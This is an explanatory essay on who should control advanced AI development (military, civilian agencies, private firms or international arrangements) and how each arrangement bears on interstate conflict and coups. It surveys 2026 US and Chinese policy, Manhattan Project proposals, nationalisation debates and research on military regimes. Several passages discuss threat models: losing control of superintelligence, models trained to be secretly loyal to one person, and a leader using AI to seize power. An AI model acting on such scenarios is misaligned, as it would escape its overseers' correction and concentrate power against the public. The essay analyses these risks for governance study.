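# Military, Civilian, Private or International Control of Advanced AI and the Risk of Conflict

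## What would military control of AI development mean, and who controls it now?

Military control of AI development means that armed forces or a defence ministry decide what researchers work on, who has access to the resulting systems and when to use them. The debate concerns advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems that companies now build and the more capable successors they are aiming for. Some writers want a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the US Army's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. Others fear that such a project would make war between states more likely or give a small group the means to seize power at home.

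No armed force has run an advanced AI project long enough for anyone to study the results. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from other sources, such as military governments, officers' advice to civilian leaders, coups and the history of atomic research. As of the end of 2026, private companies build the leading models in the United States and China. The two governments buy from these companies, bargain with them and hold legal powers over them.

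### What counts as military control

Civilian control of the armed forces means that officials who are not serving officers make the final decisions on armed force, and that officers obey them. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War) is led by a civilian secretary, Pete Hegseth, rather than by the officer corps. If Hegseth took charge of a company's research, AI development would be under military control, but the armed forces would still be under civilian control. Much of the argument about coups is over whether that civilian control would last.

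Military control of AI differs from military use. An army can give all its staff a commercial chatbot while the company that made it alone decides what to train next. Military control also differs from government ownership, because a state can own a laboratory and let civilians run it. The US Energy Department, a civilian agency, owns the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. It also supplies the computing for the Genesis Mission, which Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* describes as a government programme to apply AI to scientific research. The Pentagon plans to use the results but does not run the programme.

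Centralisation means combining several AI projects into one. Two companies could merge their projects without military involvement, and a defence ministry could fund many competing projects rather than one.

Security regulation can be hard to distinguish from military control because the same agencies can be involved in both. President Donald Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a classified process to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon and has always been led by a military officer, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A Pentagon agency therefore assesses the models, but the developer still decides whether to build and release them. Companies may choose to show the government a covered model up to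 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order expressly creates no mandatory licence or permit.

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, similarly distinguishes commercial from military systems by who builds and governs them as well as by what they do. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that performs at or above human level across many fields.) Commercial developers, he argues, are accountable to regulators, customers and the public, while state programmes are accountable to a secret chain of command and are guided by deterrence and pre-emption. The distinction is useful, but it is a conceptual taxonomy that Max does not test on cases. He also groups together traits that can occur separately. He says state systems tend towards closed and predictable designs, but the Pentagon's current policy is to adopt the newest commercial models as fast as it can.

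### A ladder of control

Governments can gain influence over a developer gradually. Military control consists of three decisions, and the table shows who makes each one.

| Step | What is researched | Who has access | When a system is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Developer | Developer, by choosing its customers | Armed forces, within the developer's usage rules |
| Contract terms | Developer | Developer | Armed forces, within the terms both sides signed |
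| Compulsory orders | Mostly the developer | Government, as far as the order reaches | Armed forces, as far as the order reaches |
| Government direction | Officials, through a company that stays private | Officials | Officials |
| Ownership | Whichever ministry or board the state appoints | The same body | The same body |
| Military command | Officers or the defence ministry | The same hierarchy | The same hierarchy |

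When the armed forces simply buy a developer's model, they are one customer among many and influence research only through the money they spend. The developer's rules on what customers may do with the model apply to them as to everyone else, unless the contract loosens or removes those rules. A ministry with a large budget can announce that it will buy only from developers who accept its conditions, but a developer can still refuse to sell.

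A company cannot opt out of a compulsory order. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Congress wrote it with steel and machine parts in mind, and it is far from clear that a president could use it to make a company retrain a model. Compulsion can also be civilian and narrow. For example, a law could require developers to report security breaches without interfering with their research.

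Under government direction, or "soft" nationalisation, shareholders keep the company, but officials use contracts, laws or threats to set its research goals, vet its staff and decide which experiments come first. Full nationalisation also takes the company from its shareholders. It does not settle which part of the state gives the instructions, and a science ministry would have different aims from an air force.

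Under military control, the head of AI research answers to officers or to the defence minister, the staff work under military secrecy, and the people who run the laboratory belong to the same hierarchy as the people who would use its product. General Leslie Groves of the US Army had roughly this kind of control over the atomic bomb project from 1942. His control extended to organisations the army did not own. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory for him, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford.

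A government need not take the steps in order. In a war, it could go straight from purchase to command with a single decree. It could also treat one model as an ordinary product while directing work on another at the same company.

### Officers who govern, officers who advise and officers who run research

Studies of soldiers and war draw on three different situations. In some states, officers govern and decide on war themselves, as Argentina's junta did when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. In others, officers advise or press a civilian government that makes the decision. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff urged President Kennedy to bomb Cuba in October 1962, but he chose a naval blockade. Officers can also command a research programme, as General Leslie Groves did with the Manhattan Project, without authority to decide whether the country goes to war.

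A finding that military governments start more disputes does not apply directly to officers who command AI research, because a general in charge of a laboratory does not decide whether to go to war. His position could still affect that decision in several ways. He would control much of what political leaders learn about how capable the system is and how far behind the rival has fallen. He could steer the work towards attack or defence. Foreign governments might see a general in charge as a sign of hostile intent, whatever he did. At home, his organisation would have a tool that other ministries and other parts of the army lacked.

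These routes need separate evidence. Research on military rule is relevant to them mainly because officers in general may share some attitudes. Research on military advice is somewhat more relevant, since ministers will ask the person who runs a programme what it can do and whether to use it. But an adviser on air strikes and a manager of computer scientists do different jobs, and have probably had different careers.

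### The outcomes at issue

"Conflict" covers several events that political scientists count separately, and an arrangement that makes one of them rarer could make another more common.

A militarised interstate dispute is an episode in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Initiation means being the first side to do so. Most disputes never become wars. The Correlates of War project, whose data underlie much of the statistical work on conflict between states, counts a war only when sustained fighting kills at least 1,000 combatants within twelve months. Findings about disputes are therefore largely about threats and small clashes, and they may be of little use in explaining large wars. They may be even less useful for understanding sabotage by hackers, because the people who compiled these records had troops, ships and aircraft in mind, and an attack on an AI project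 might involve none of them.

A coup is an illegal seizure of executive power by people inside the state, usually with the army's help or consent. In a self-coup, a leader already in office illegally extends his power, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992 when he closed Congress with the army's backing. Coup plotters need officers to turn on the head of government, whereas a leader attempting a self-coup needs them to obey him or stand aside. Strict obedience to the president therefore protects against coups but may make a self-coup easier, unless officers also refuse illegal orders.

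Civil conflict is fighting between a government and an organised armed group within the country, or between such groups. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which keeps the most widely used list, includes a conflict between a government and rebels once it causes 25 battle deaths in a calendar year. Civil conflict can begin with a coup that only part of the army supports, as happened in Spain in 1936.

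### The United States at the end of 2026

Private companies make the decisions about frontier AI research in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI choose which models to train and when to release them, and investors pay for most of the research. The Pentagon is a customer that wants faster delivery.

Hegseth set out what the department wants in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). It was one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" fighting force, starting with seven projects. These include Swarm Forge, in which combat units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network is to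 produce AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence about an enemy's technology into a new weapon in hours rather than years. GenAI.mil gives the department's three million soldiers and civilian staff access to commercial models.

As Hegseth describes them, all seven projects apply AI models, and none is meant to train a frontier model. He wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, so the developers decide when that period begins. He also prefers competition among small teams to central planning, so the strategy combines extensive military use with very little centralisation. However, the public text is incomplete evidence, because the memorandum has classified annexes with their own special initiatives,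 which could include a secret programme to build models.

Hegseth went beyond ordinary purchasing when he told his officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The same demand was behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026. This is the contract-terms step on the ladder, where the armed forces take over decisions about how the AI is used while the company keeps its research.

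The memorandum also gives some idea of what the present leadership would prioritize in a laboratory of its own. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a system's behavior matches what its makers intend. He sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he told the Pentagon's AI office at the launch to devise measures of how fast it puts AI into service. All this concerns putting finished products into use, so it is only weak evidence of how the Pentagon would manage research on a system that nobody yet understood.

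The AI office's record also suggests a focus on adoption. The Pentagon formed it in late 2021 as the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), out of several smaller units, and moved it under the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, in August 2025. The CDAO's website describes its chief's task as spreading data, analytics and AI through the department and speeding their adoption. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reports a request of $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in the 2026 budget, much of it for unmanned aircraft, vehicles and vessels, and only $200 million specifically for AI and automation. These sums are modest by the industry's standards. Hegseth puts private investment in American AI at hundreds of billions of dollars and proposes to draw on it through partnerships.

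On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) the Super Intelligence Office, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports the department's statement that existing programmes and dealings with industry will continue unchanged. The office's chief, Cameron Stanley, now speaks of "sovereign Super Intelligence", but neither account reports any plan for the office to build a frontier model.

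The name comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, but the order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The new term covers exactly what the existing statute calls artificial intelligence, including spam filters. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) gives the statutory definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

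The armed services have adopted the new vocabulary. In October, the Navy told all its commands to use it in everything from operational orders to wargame documents (Simkins, *A ‘super’ rebrand*, 2026). The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. According to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), only Congress can change the statute, and the order leaves open whether the proposal will be made public. For now, when an American official announces a "super intelligence" programme, the term does not indicate how capable the system is.

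The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is a task force without troops, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to the Hindustan Times's account of the charter, its three vice chairs are Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office, and its members include Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance. None of them is a serving officer. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), so the Pentagon has strong influence over it but does not command it. The group has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due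 around 1 February 2027.

The Force can coordinate and recommend. Clayton said on 17 October that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and the Force is considering whether to make developers report incidents, according to MeriTalk (2026). That would be a narrow, civilian kind of compulsory order. The Justice Department has since set up its own task force to coordinate AI-related prosecutions and lawsuits and to deal with Clayton's group, as Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains.

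For now, AI companies largely supervise themselves. The leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September. In early December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported on another meeting between the companies and the government. The companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want an independent committee to start work by 31 January 2027. Nothing the administration had announced by early December would transfer research decisions to the Pentagon.

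### China

China's military, the People's Liberation Army, belongs to the ruling Communist Party and answers to it through the Central Military Commission. Xi Jinping leads both the party and the commission. China therefore has civilian control in the sense that a party politician commands the officers, but it has no independent legislature or court that could stop the party from giving a company's technology to the army.

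The party's policy of military-civil fusion aims to make companies, universities and the armed forces share technology, people and facilities. In 2017 the party created a central commission for the policy, headed by Xi. In July of that year the State Council, China's cabinet, applied the policy to AI in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The plan calls for AI technology to pass both ways between military and civilian users, and lists command decisions and defence equipment among the uses. Chinese leaders have since used the term "military-civil fusion" less in public and speak more of integrated national strategies and capabilities, but the change of wording is not evidence that they have given up the aim.

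Private developers nevertheless build many of China's best models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba is a listed company with foreign shareholders. The state's power over such companies comes partly from law. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and assist state intelligence work. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the authorities to requisition civilian property once the country mobilises, and the Company Law requires companies to accommodate party organisations. These laws give the state wide powers to compel companies, and the party can use its presence inside them to direct their work. But the laws do not put any private developer's research under the army's command, and one cannot tell from them how often officials use these powers.

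Military-civil fusion is therefore easy to misread from abroad. The Chinese state's power to compel laboratories does not mean that it already commands them, so an American planner would be wrong to treat every Chinese laboratory as a military one, or to treat DeepSeek as an ordinary start-up. Openly shared research does little to settle the matter because, as Max argues, techniques can pass from commercial to military programmes without building trust. Planners in Beijing face much the same difficulty in judging American companies, given the Defense Production Act and the Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful use".

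## Why do some people want defence command of advanced AI, and why do others oppose it?

Under the best-known American proposals for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, the government would direct the research, but none of the proposals clearly includes military command. Supporters argue that private companies cannot protect a decisive weapon from foreign spies and have no right to command one. Opponents answer that a declared national race would provoke China and give a few people at home too much power. Much of the dispute is therefore about state control in general, and the arguments for it support military control only if a civilian agency or a well-guarded company could not do the job.

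### What the main proposals ask for

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for a government AI project in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that it would be under way by 2027 or 2028, with the leading companies merging more or less voluntarily, Congress providing trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. The Pentagon might deal with the companies as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which design weapons under contract. Aschenbrenner allowed that the researchers could end up employed by the armed forces, but his plan did not require it. He noted that the plan would leave more in private hands than nuclear policy does, because American companies may make parts for nuclear weapons but may never hold a finished one.

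As its first recommendation, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) urges Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, and all twelve members approved the report. They want the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense to give a "DX" rating to the goods that AI developers need. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others. The Pentagon would therefore decide who gets scarce equipment first, but the commissioners do not say who would direct the research. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article by a freelance journalist, criticises them for urging a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

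The most detailed plan is in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence officers and AI researchers. Harris and Harris think that if one department has to oversee a national project, it should probably be the Energy Department, with support from the Pentagon's research and cyber commands, the NSA and the CIA. Most of the energy and security specialists they asked, some of them government officials, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. Harris and Harris therefore want a partnership in which companies build the system and officials supervise security, the control of the AI and the chain of command. Private investors would keep paying for most of it. The largest cloud companies were expecting to spend $300 billion on infrastructure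 in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget.

### The case for state command

Supporters of a national project first point to the risk of theft. Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Aschenbrenner argues that an American lead is worthless while China can copy the leading companies' weights and research. Harris and Harris add that American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies but Chinese agencies can, so the Chinese government may know more about OpenAI's newest work than the American government does. They describe how a private company close to superintelligence could lose the race if Chinese agents copied what they needed, quietly sabotaged the company's further work and passed the technology to Chinese firms to finish.

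Supporters also argue that if superintelligence can design weapons and break into any network, whoever commands it has military power, which democracies put under elected governments. Aschenbrenner compares a private superintelligence to a nuclear arsenal owned by a chief executive. He distrusts the companies' own safeguards, which he says collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He probably means November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days. He trusts the state more because it has courts, a legislature and generals who refuse illegal orders, and these checks have lasted for centuries. He also wants the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials, because in the Manhattan Project even the vice president did not know about the bomb.

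Harris and Harris are less confident that existing institutions would be enough. They warn that a political appointee with a four-year term might hold more power than any leader in history. They want safeguards in place before the system exists, modelled on the command of nuclear weapons. Several people would have to approve major decisions independently, and overseers would talk to researchers directly instead of relying on the project's managers. The project would also need a way to check the instructions operators give the AI. That is harder than checking a nuclear order, because an operator can ask a general-purpose system for almost anything.

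The remaining argument is that a large lead would make the world safer. Aschenbrenner imagines officials who have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months after worrying safety tests, just as intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights. A government with a secure lead could accept the delay, whereas competing companies might not be able to. The government could then offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. He wants the United States to enforce this arrangement if necessary. Harris and Harris go further and want American agencies to actively slow China's progress.

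### *The Manhattan Trap*

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. It takes its assumptions from advocates of a race and does not defend them.

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this to be true, the technology must improve suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and it must be able to defeat nuclear deterrence.
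2. States act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. A state that did not understand this would have no reason to race.
3. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded.
4. A sudden jump in ability would leave researchers little time to learn how to control the system. If they lost control of something that could defeat armies, the result would be catastrophic.
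5. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states.
6. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only because it expected others to do so.

The claim about war needs the most support. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not attack a project, and find a problem with each. The rival might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. The project might stay secret, but this is unlikely because it needs enormous data centres and power supplies. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to slow down for safety. Good security does not remove the danger, because a rival that cannot keep up by stealing has more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which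 the players who were behind regularly turned to military action. This is weak evidence, because the players did not face the deaths that a real war would cause.

The last step is a point in game theory. Many people assume that an arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma instead. Each side does best if both hold back, but would rather race than be the only one holding back. Their illustrative payoffs, with the first state's payoff first, are:

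| | Second state holds back | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| First state holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| First state races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the first state thinks the second will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than one in nine. This is why the paper argues that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

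The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A government that expected to control superintelligence and gain a great deal from being its only owner might put that payoff at 12. Racing would then be better at every value of *p*, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. The paper also gives an example in which racing is rational. A government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build if it does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. So the argument is convincing only if leaders believe the dangers of winning are very large.

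Both sides agree that a project of this size would be visible. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states could verify a ban, while Harris and Harris conclude that China would know about an American project from the start and try to disrupt it. None of the national security professionals Harris and Harris interviewed took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and the chip-level monitoring that might make cooperation possible is years away. Harris and Harris concede that a race could escalate without limit, possibly to nuclear war, but they consider mutual sabotage more likely.

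*The Manhattan Trap* argues against a race to superintelligence under anyone's command. If superintelligence would disarm China, Beijing would have reason to fear it whether OpenAI or the army controlled it. Harris and Harris likewise predict that sabotage is just as likely if the companies continue alone. Showing that military command in particular increases the danger would require evidence that rivals respond to who is in charge as well as to what the system can do.

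### One project or several

Merging the companies would raise problems even under a civilian agency. The most careful discussion of these problems is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note. It finds it very unclear whether one project would be better than several, but its best guess is that one would be worse because it would concentrate power.

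A single project would have no Western competitors, whose staff would be the outsiders with the most skill and motive to notice misconduct. They might discover, for instance, that someone had trained a model to be secretly loyal to one person. A monopoly would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind it. The president has limited time, so a single project would probably have closer ties to the White House than any one of five projects would. To limit these problems, the government could license companies to sell the project's models, or forbid the project to lobby politicians. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because a very powerful project could ignore them, whereas a company with competitors must keep serving its customers to survive.

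Another objection to defence command is secrecy. Katzke and Futerman expect a project in a race to work quickly and without public input, so that nobody outside could judge whether its safeguards worked. A civilian project could be just as secret, as the civilian-run American nuclear weapons laboratories are. But a military project would have secrecy rules from the beginning, and a government would find it harder to publish the project's safety results.

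Concentrating all Western computing power in one place could ease or intensify the race with China. The United States might gain a larger lead and feel able to slow down later. But China might merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal American work, or blockade Taiwan, whose factories make most advanced AI chips. Forethought also points out that politicians who had created a project to beat China would find it hard to pause it when a pause mattered most.

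### The nationalisation debate of 2026

In 2026 the debate in Washington turned to buying shares in AI companies. By 5 June, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials had held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profits (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*).

Adam Thierer objects to all such plans in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and counts even minority stakes and profit-sharing as "soft" nationalisation. He argues that companies find out which ideas work by competing, while officials who own part of the industry have to guess which firms and technical methods deserve support. He prefers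 broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Although his concerns are innovation and freedom rather than war, a defence ministry that chose one technical approach for the whole country would make the mistake he fears, and secrecy would make it harder to discover.

The Pentagon already has a related problem in other industries. The Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* describes a proposal to let a Pentagon office buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, chemicals and batteries until 2037. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, asks who would get the contract if the Pentagon owned part of one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. A Pentagon that owned part of OpenAI would face the same question whenever Anthropic or Google bid for a contract.

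Shares do not necessarily bring control, however. Observer's *Nvidia's Governance Gaps Show Why Critical Tech Companies Need a National Security Officer* (2026) reports that the government's 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel came without a board seat or any right to information, and that officials agreed to vote with the board. Officials can have more influence without owning anything. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that Michael said he would use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate. If such threats began to determine what the companies research, the military would in effect control them even though they were still private.

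The left-wing journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the state to take over AI companies completely. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men should not own. He objects to a bill drafted by Anthropic that, by his account, would let regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he meant expropriation. He also complains that the industry is embedding itself in what he calls the "Security State". Handing the industry to the Pentagon would bring the two closer together, so his argument supports state control but not military control.

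In *The CEO and the Spy*, written after reports that American intelligence agencies considered a buyer of Nvidia's chips to be a Chinese spy, Higdon also argues that private ownership puts military decisions beyond democratic oversight. Like Aschenbrenner, he wants a powerful technology to be accountable to the public. But an elected government can provide that accountability through a civilian board or an ordinary regulator, and much of what a defence ministry does is hidden from voters.

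### Does protection from theft require military command?

Preventing theft is the most practical argument for a state project, and Aschenbrenner thinks it is sufficient by itself. It is uncertain how bad the problem is now. Harris and Harris write that Chinese agents have "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory, and report insiders' claims that foreign states regularly stole model weights. The insiders are anonymous, and Harris and Harris have blacked out parts of their text. The public cases in their introduction include a Google engineer who took trade secrets and hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff. These cases show that China is trying to steal AI technology, but not that it has copied a leading model.

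Harris and Harris say that protection would require strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers. Data centres would have to be far from cities, with servers set back from the walls so that nobody outside could read their electromagnetic signals. Builders would need to replace Chinese components, some of which no other country makes. Teams that have studied existing data centres have provisionally concluded that they cannot meet this standard. The secure data centre would also need protection against sabotage, because if an enemy destroyed it, the developer would have to stop work or move its model weights to a less secure one.

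Companies could do much of this themselves. They can choose remote sites and design new buildings, and Harris and Harris think private background checks can be faster and better than official security clearances. Some repairs are cheap. They describe an attack costing about $20,000 that could disable a data centre worth billions for six months, and say preventing it would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Companies can afford such repairs, so any that have not made them lack a motive. A former OpenAI researcher told them he suspected the company expected only mild punishment for poor security and feared losing the race if it slowed down to improve. A law with heavy penalties could give companies a stronger reason to act. Observer makes a similar point about Nvidia, which disclosed in May 2026 that it had no chief compliance officer. Since no office in Washington can watch every shipment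 and customer, companies need their own senior official responsible for national security.

Other measures do need the state. The standards for blocking electromagnetic leaks are secret, and intelligence agencies know things about foreign spies that they cannot publish. Companies have neither the legal right to attack hackers abroad nor the means to defend a building against missiles. But government agencies can supply all this without choosing what the researchers study. Lockheed Martin's own engineers design secret aircraft under Pentagon security rules, and the nuclear weapons laboratories are under civilian control. Forethought notes that the government could provide or require strong security for several AI projects at once.

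The theft argument therefore supports strict security rules, substantial government help and perhaps official control of security inside the companies, but it does not show that officers should direct the research. Military command would not guarantee security either, since Soviet spies obtained important secrets from the army's own atomic project. Forethought expects a single large project to be harder to steal from, but it also expects spies to try harder, and it cannot say which effect would be larger. Katzke and Futerman add that putting everything in one place makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

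State-level security might increase the risk of conflict. The specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed insisted that defence alone would fail and that the project must run offensive operations against its rivals from the first day. If they are right, American agents would have to sabotage Chinese projects to protect their own. A company that only guards its buildings would provoke rivals less, but it would also be less safe.

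### The facts in dispute

The two sides disagree about how careful a military hierarchy would be. Aschenbrenner expects a government chain of command to take dangerous decisions seriously, but he is not confident that it would be competent, and *The Project* contains no evidence that officers take fewer risks than executives. Hegseth's memorandum is weak evidence of how officers would behave, and their record in deciding on the use of force is a better guide.

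The two sides also disagree about how China would react. Harris and Harris doubt that Beijing could try much harder than it already does. They point to the one trillion yuan investment in AI infrastructure that it announced within days of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture. Forethought expects a merged Western project to make China speed up. The timing of the Chinese announcement does not settle the disagreement. If China was responding to Stargate, it was responding to a private venture, which suggests that putting American companies under military command might change less than either side supposes.

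Aschenbrenner fears a coup by a chief executive more than one by a general, because soldiers can refuse illegal orders. But he also says a chief executive with superintelligence could seize power without his employees' help, since AI would be doing most of their work. A general or a president could do the same if AI systems had replaced the soldiers and clerks who might otherwise refuse.

How the companies behave is the easiest of these questions to investigate, but much of the evidence is private. Harris and Harris report dozens of complaints that companies filter what they tell the government and stop technical staff from speaking to officials. One former OpenAI researcher told them that the board only pretends to oversee the company, though some current employees disagreed. Forethought thinks competition can also improve behaviour, because companies examine one another's models and publish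 safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Inspectors with a legal right to question researchers could find out which description is more accurate without taking over the companies.

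## Do governments run by soldiers start more international conflicts?

Several political scientists have found that military governments start more disputes with other countries than civilian dictatorships do, but it is less clear that military rule is the cause. Kim (2016), the main critic of this research, argues in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* that armies tend to take power in countries with hostile neighbours, and that these countries would have more disputes whoever governed them. These studies are only indirect evidence about officers who might run an AI project, but they provide the most data on whether soldiers with power use force more readily than civilians.

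### What the studies found

Many scholars of international relations believe that officers are more cautious than civilians about starting a conflict because officers know what combat is like. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser, 2004) was the first quantitative test of this belief. It found that states under military governance were more likely to start militarised conflicts, by a margin that chance alone would rarely produce. Sechser suggests that officers in countries like the United States may be cautious because they answer to civilians. Civilian superiors can punish an officer for a failed operation, which gives him a reason to be careful that a military ruler lacks.

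Brian Lai and Dan Slater (2006) compared how many militarised disputes authoritarian governments started each year between 1950 and 1992. Dictatorships that relied on the army started more than those that relied on a ruling party, and this was also true when only violent disputes were counted. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans (2010) followed individual leaders from year to year and found that military dictators and monarchs were more likely than civilian dictators to be involved in a war. Debs and Goemans did not claim that military dictators were more likely to start one. Jessica Weeks (2012) studied pairs of countries after 1945 and found that dictators with a military background who ruled alone were the most likely to start a dispute with the other country in a given year.

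Two other studies are closer to the question about AI, because they include countries that officers influence but do not rule. Seung-Whan Choi and Patrick James (2008) found more militarised disputes where the armed forces had more influence over the government. Peter White's *Generals in the Cabinet* (2021) found that governments started conflicts more often when officers held senior posts in them. But a president who expects a war has good reason to bring generals into his cabinet, so the danger of war may lead to the appointments rather than result from them.

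Researchers often disagree about which governments were military. *Trigger-happy?* (Siverson and Johnson, 2016) compared Weeks's list of authoritarian leaders with Lai and Slater's for the years both cover. Weeks lists 105 leaders of juntas, which are groups of officers who rule together, and Lai and Slater list 50, but only 16 leaders are on both lists. The lists agree more on military rulers of every kind, with totals of 165 and 185 and 121 leaders in common. It is somewhat reassuring that researchers reached similar conclusions from such different lists, but because they were mostly studying different leaders, they did not confirm one another's results about juntas.

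Siverson and Johnson also measured how soon a new leader starts a first dispute. Leopoldo Galtieri became head of Argentina's junta in December 1981, less than four months before it invaded the Falkland Islands. To find out whether such speed was typical, they timed leaders who took office between 1946 and 1999, of whom 509 started at least one dispute and 329 started one that involved force. They took five categories of military ruler from the earlier studies. Rulers in every category except Lai and Slater's juntas started disputes significantly sooner than other leaders, and no category of civilian dictator did. However, the main comparison takes account only of the type of government. Some of these officers may have started disputes early because they seized power in the middle of a quarrel that their predecessors had begun, rather than because they were hasty.

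### Why officers in power might use force more often

Weeks's explanation begins with training. Officers spend their careers preparing to use force, so she expects them to see it as a normal tool of policy, distrust diplomacy and worry about the consequences of doing nothing. If she is right, officers would bring these views to any job, including running an AI laboratory. In contrast, Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that professional officers see many threats and want more weapons, but regard war as a last resort. Both could be partly right, since an officer who exaggerates a rival's strength may demand a larger budget and also be reluctant to fight.

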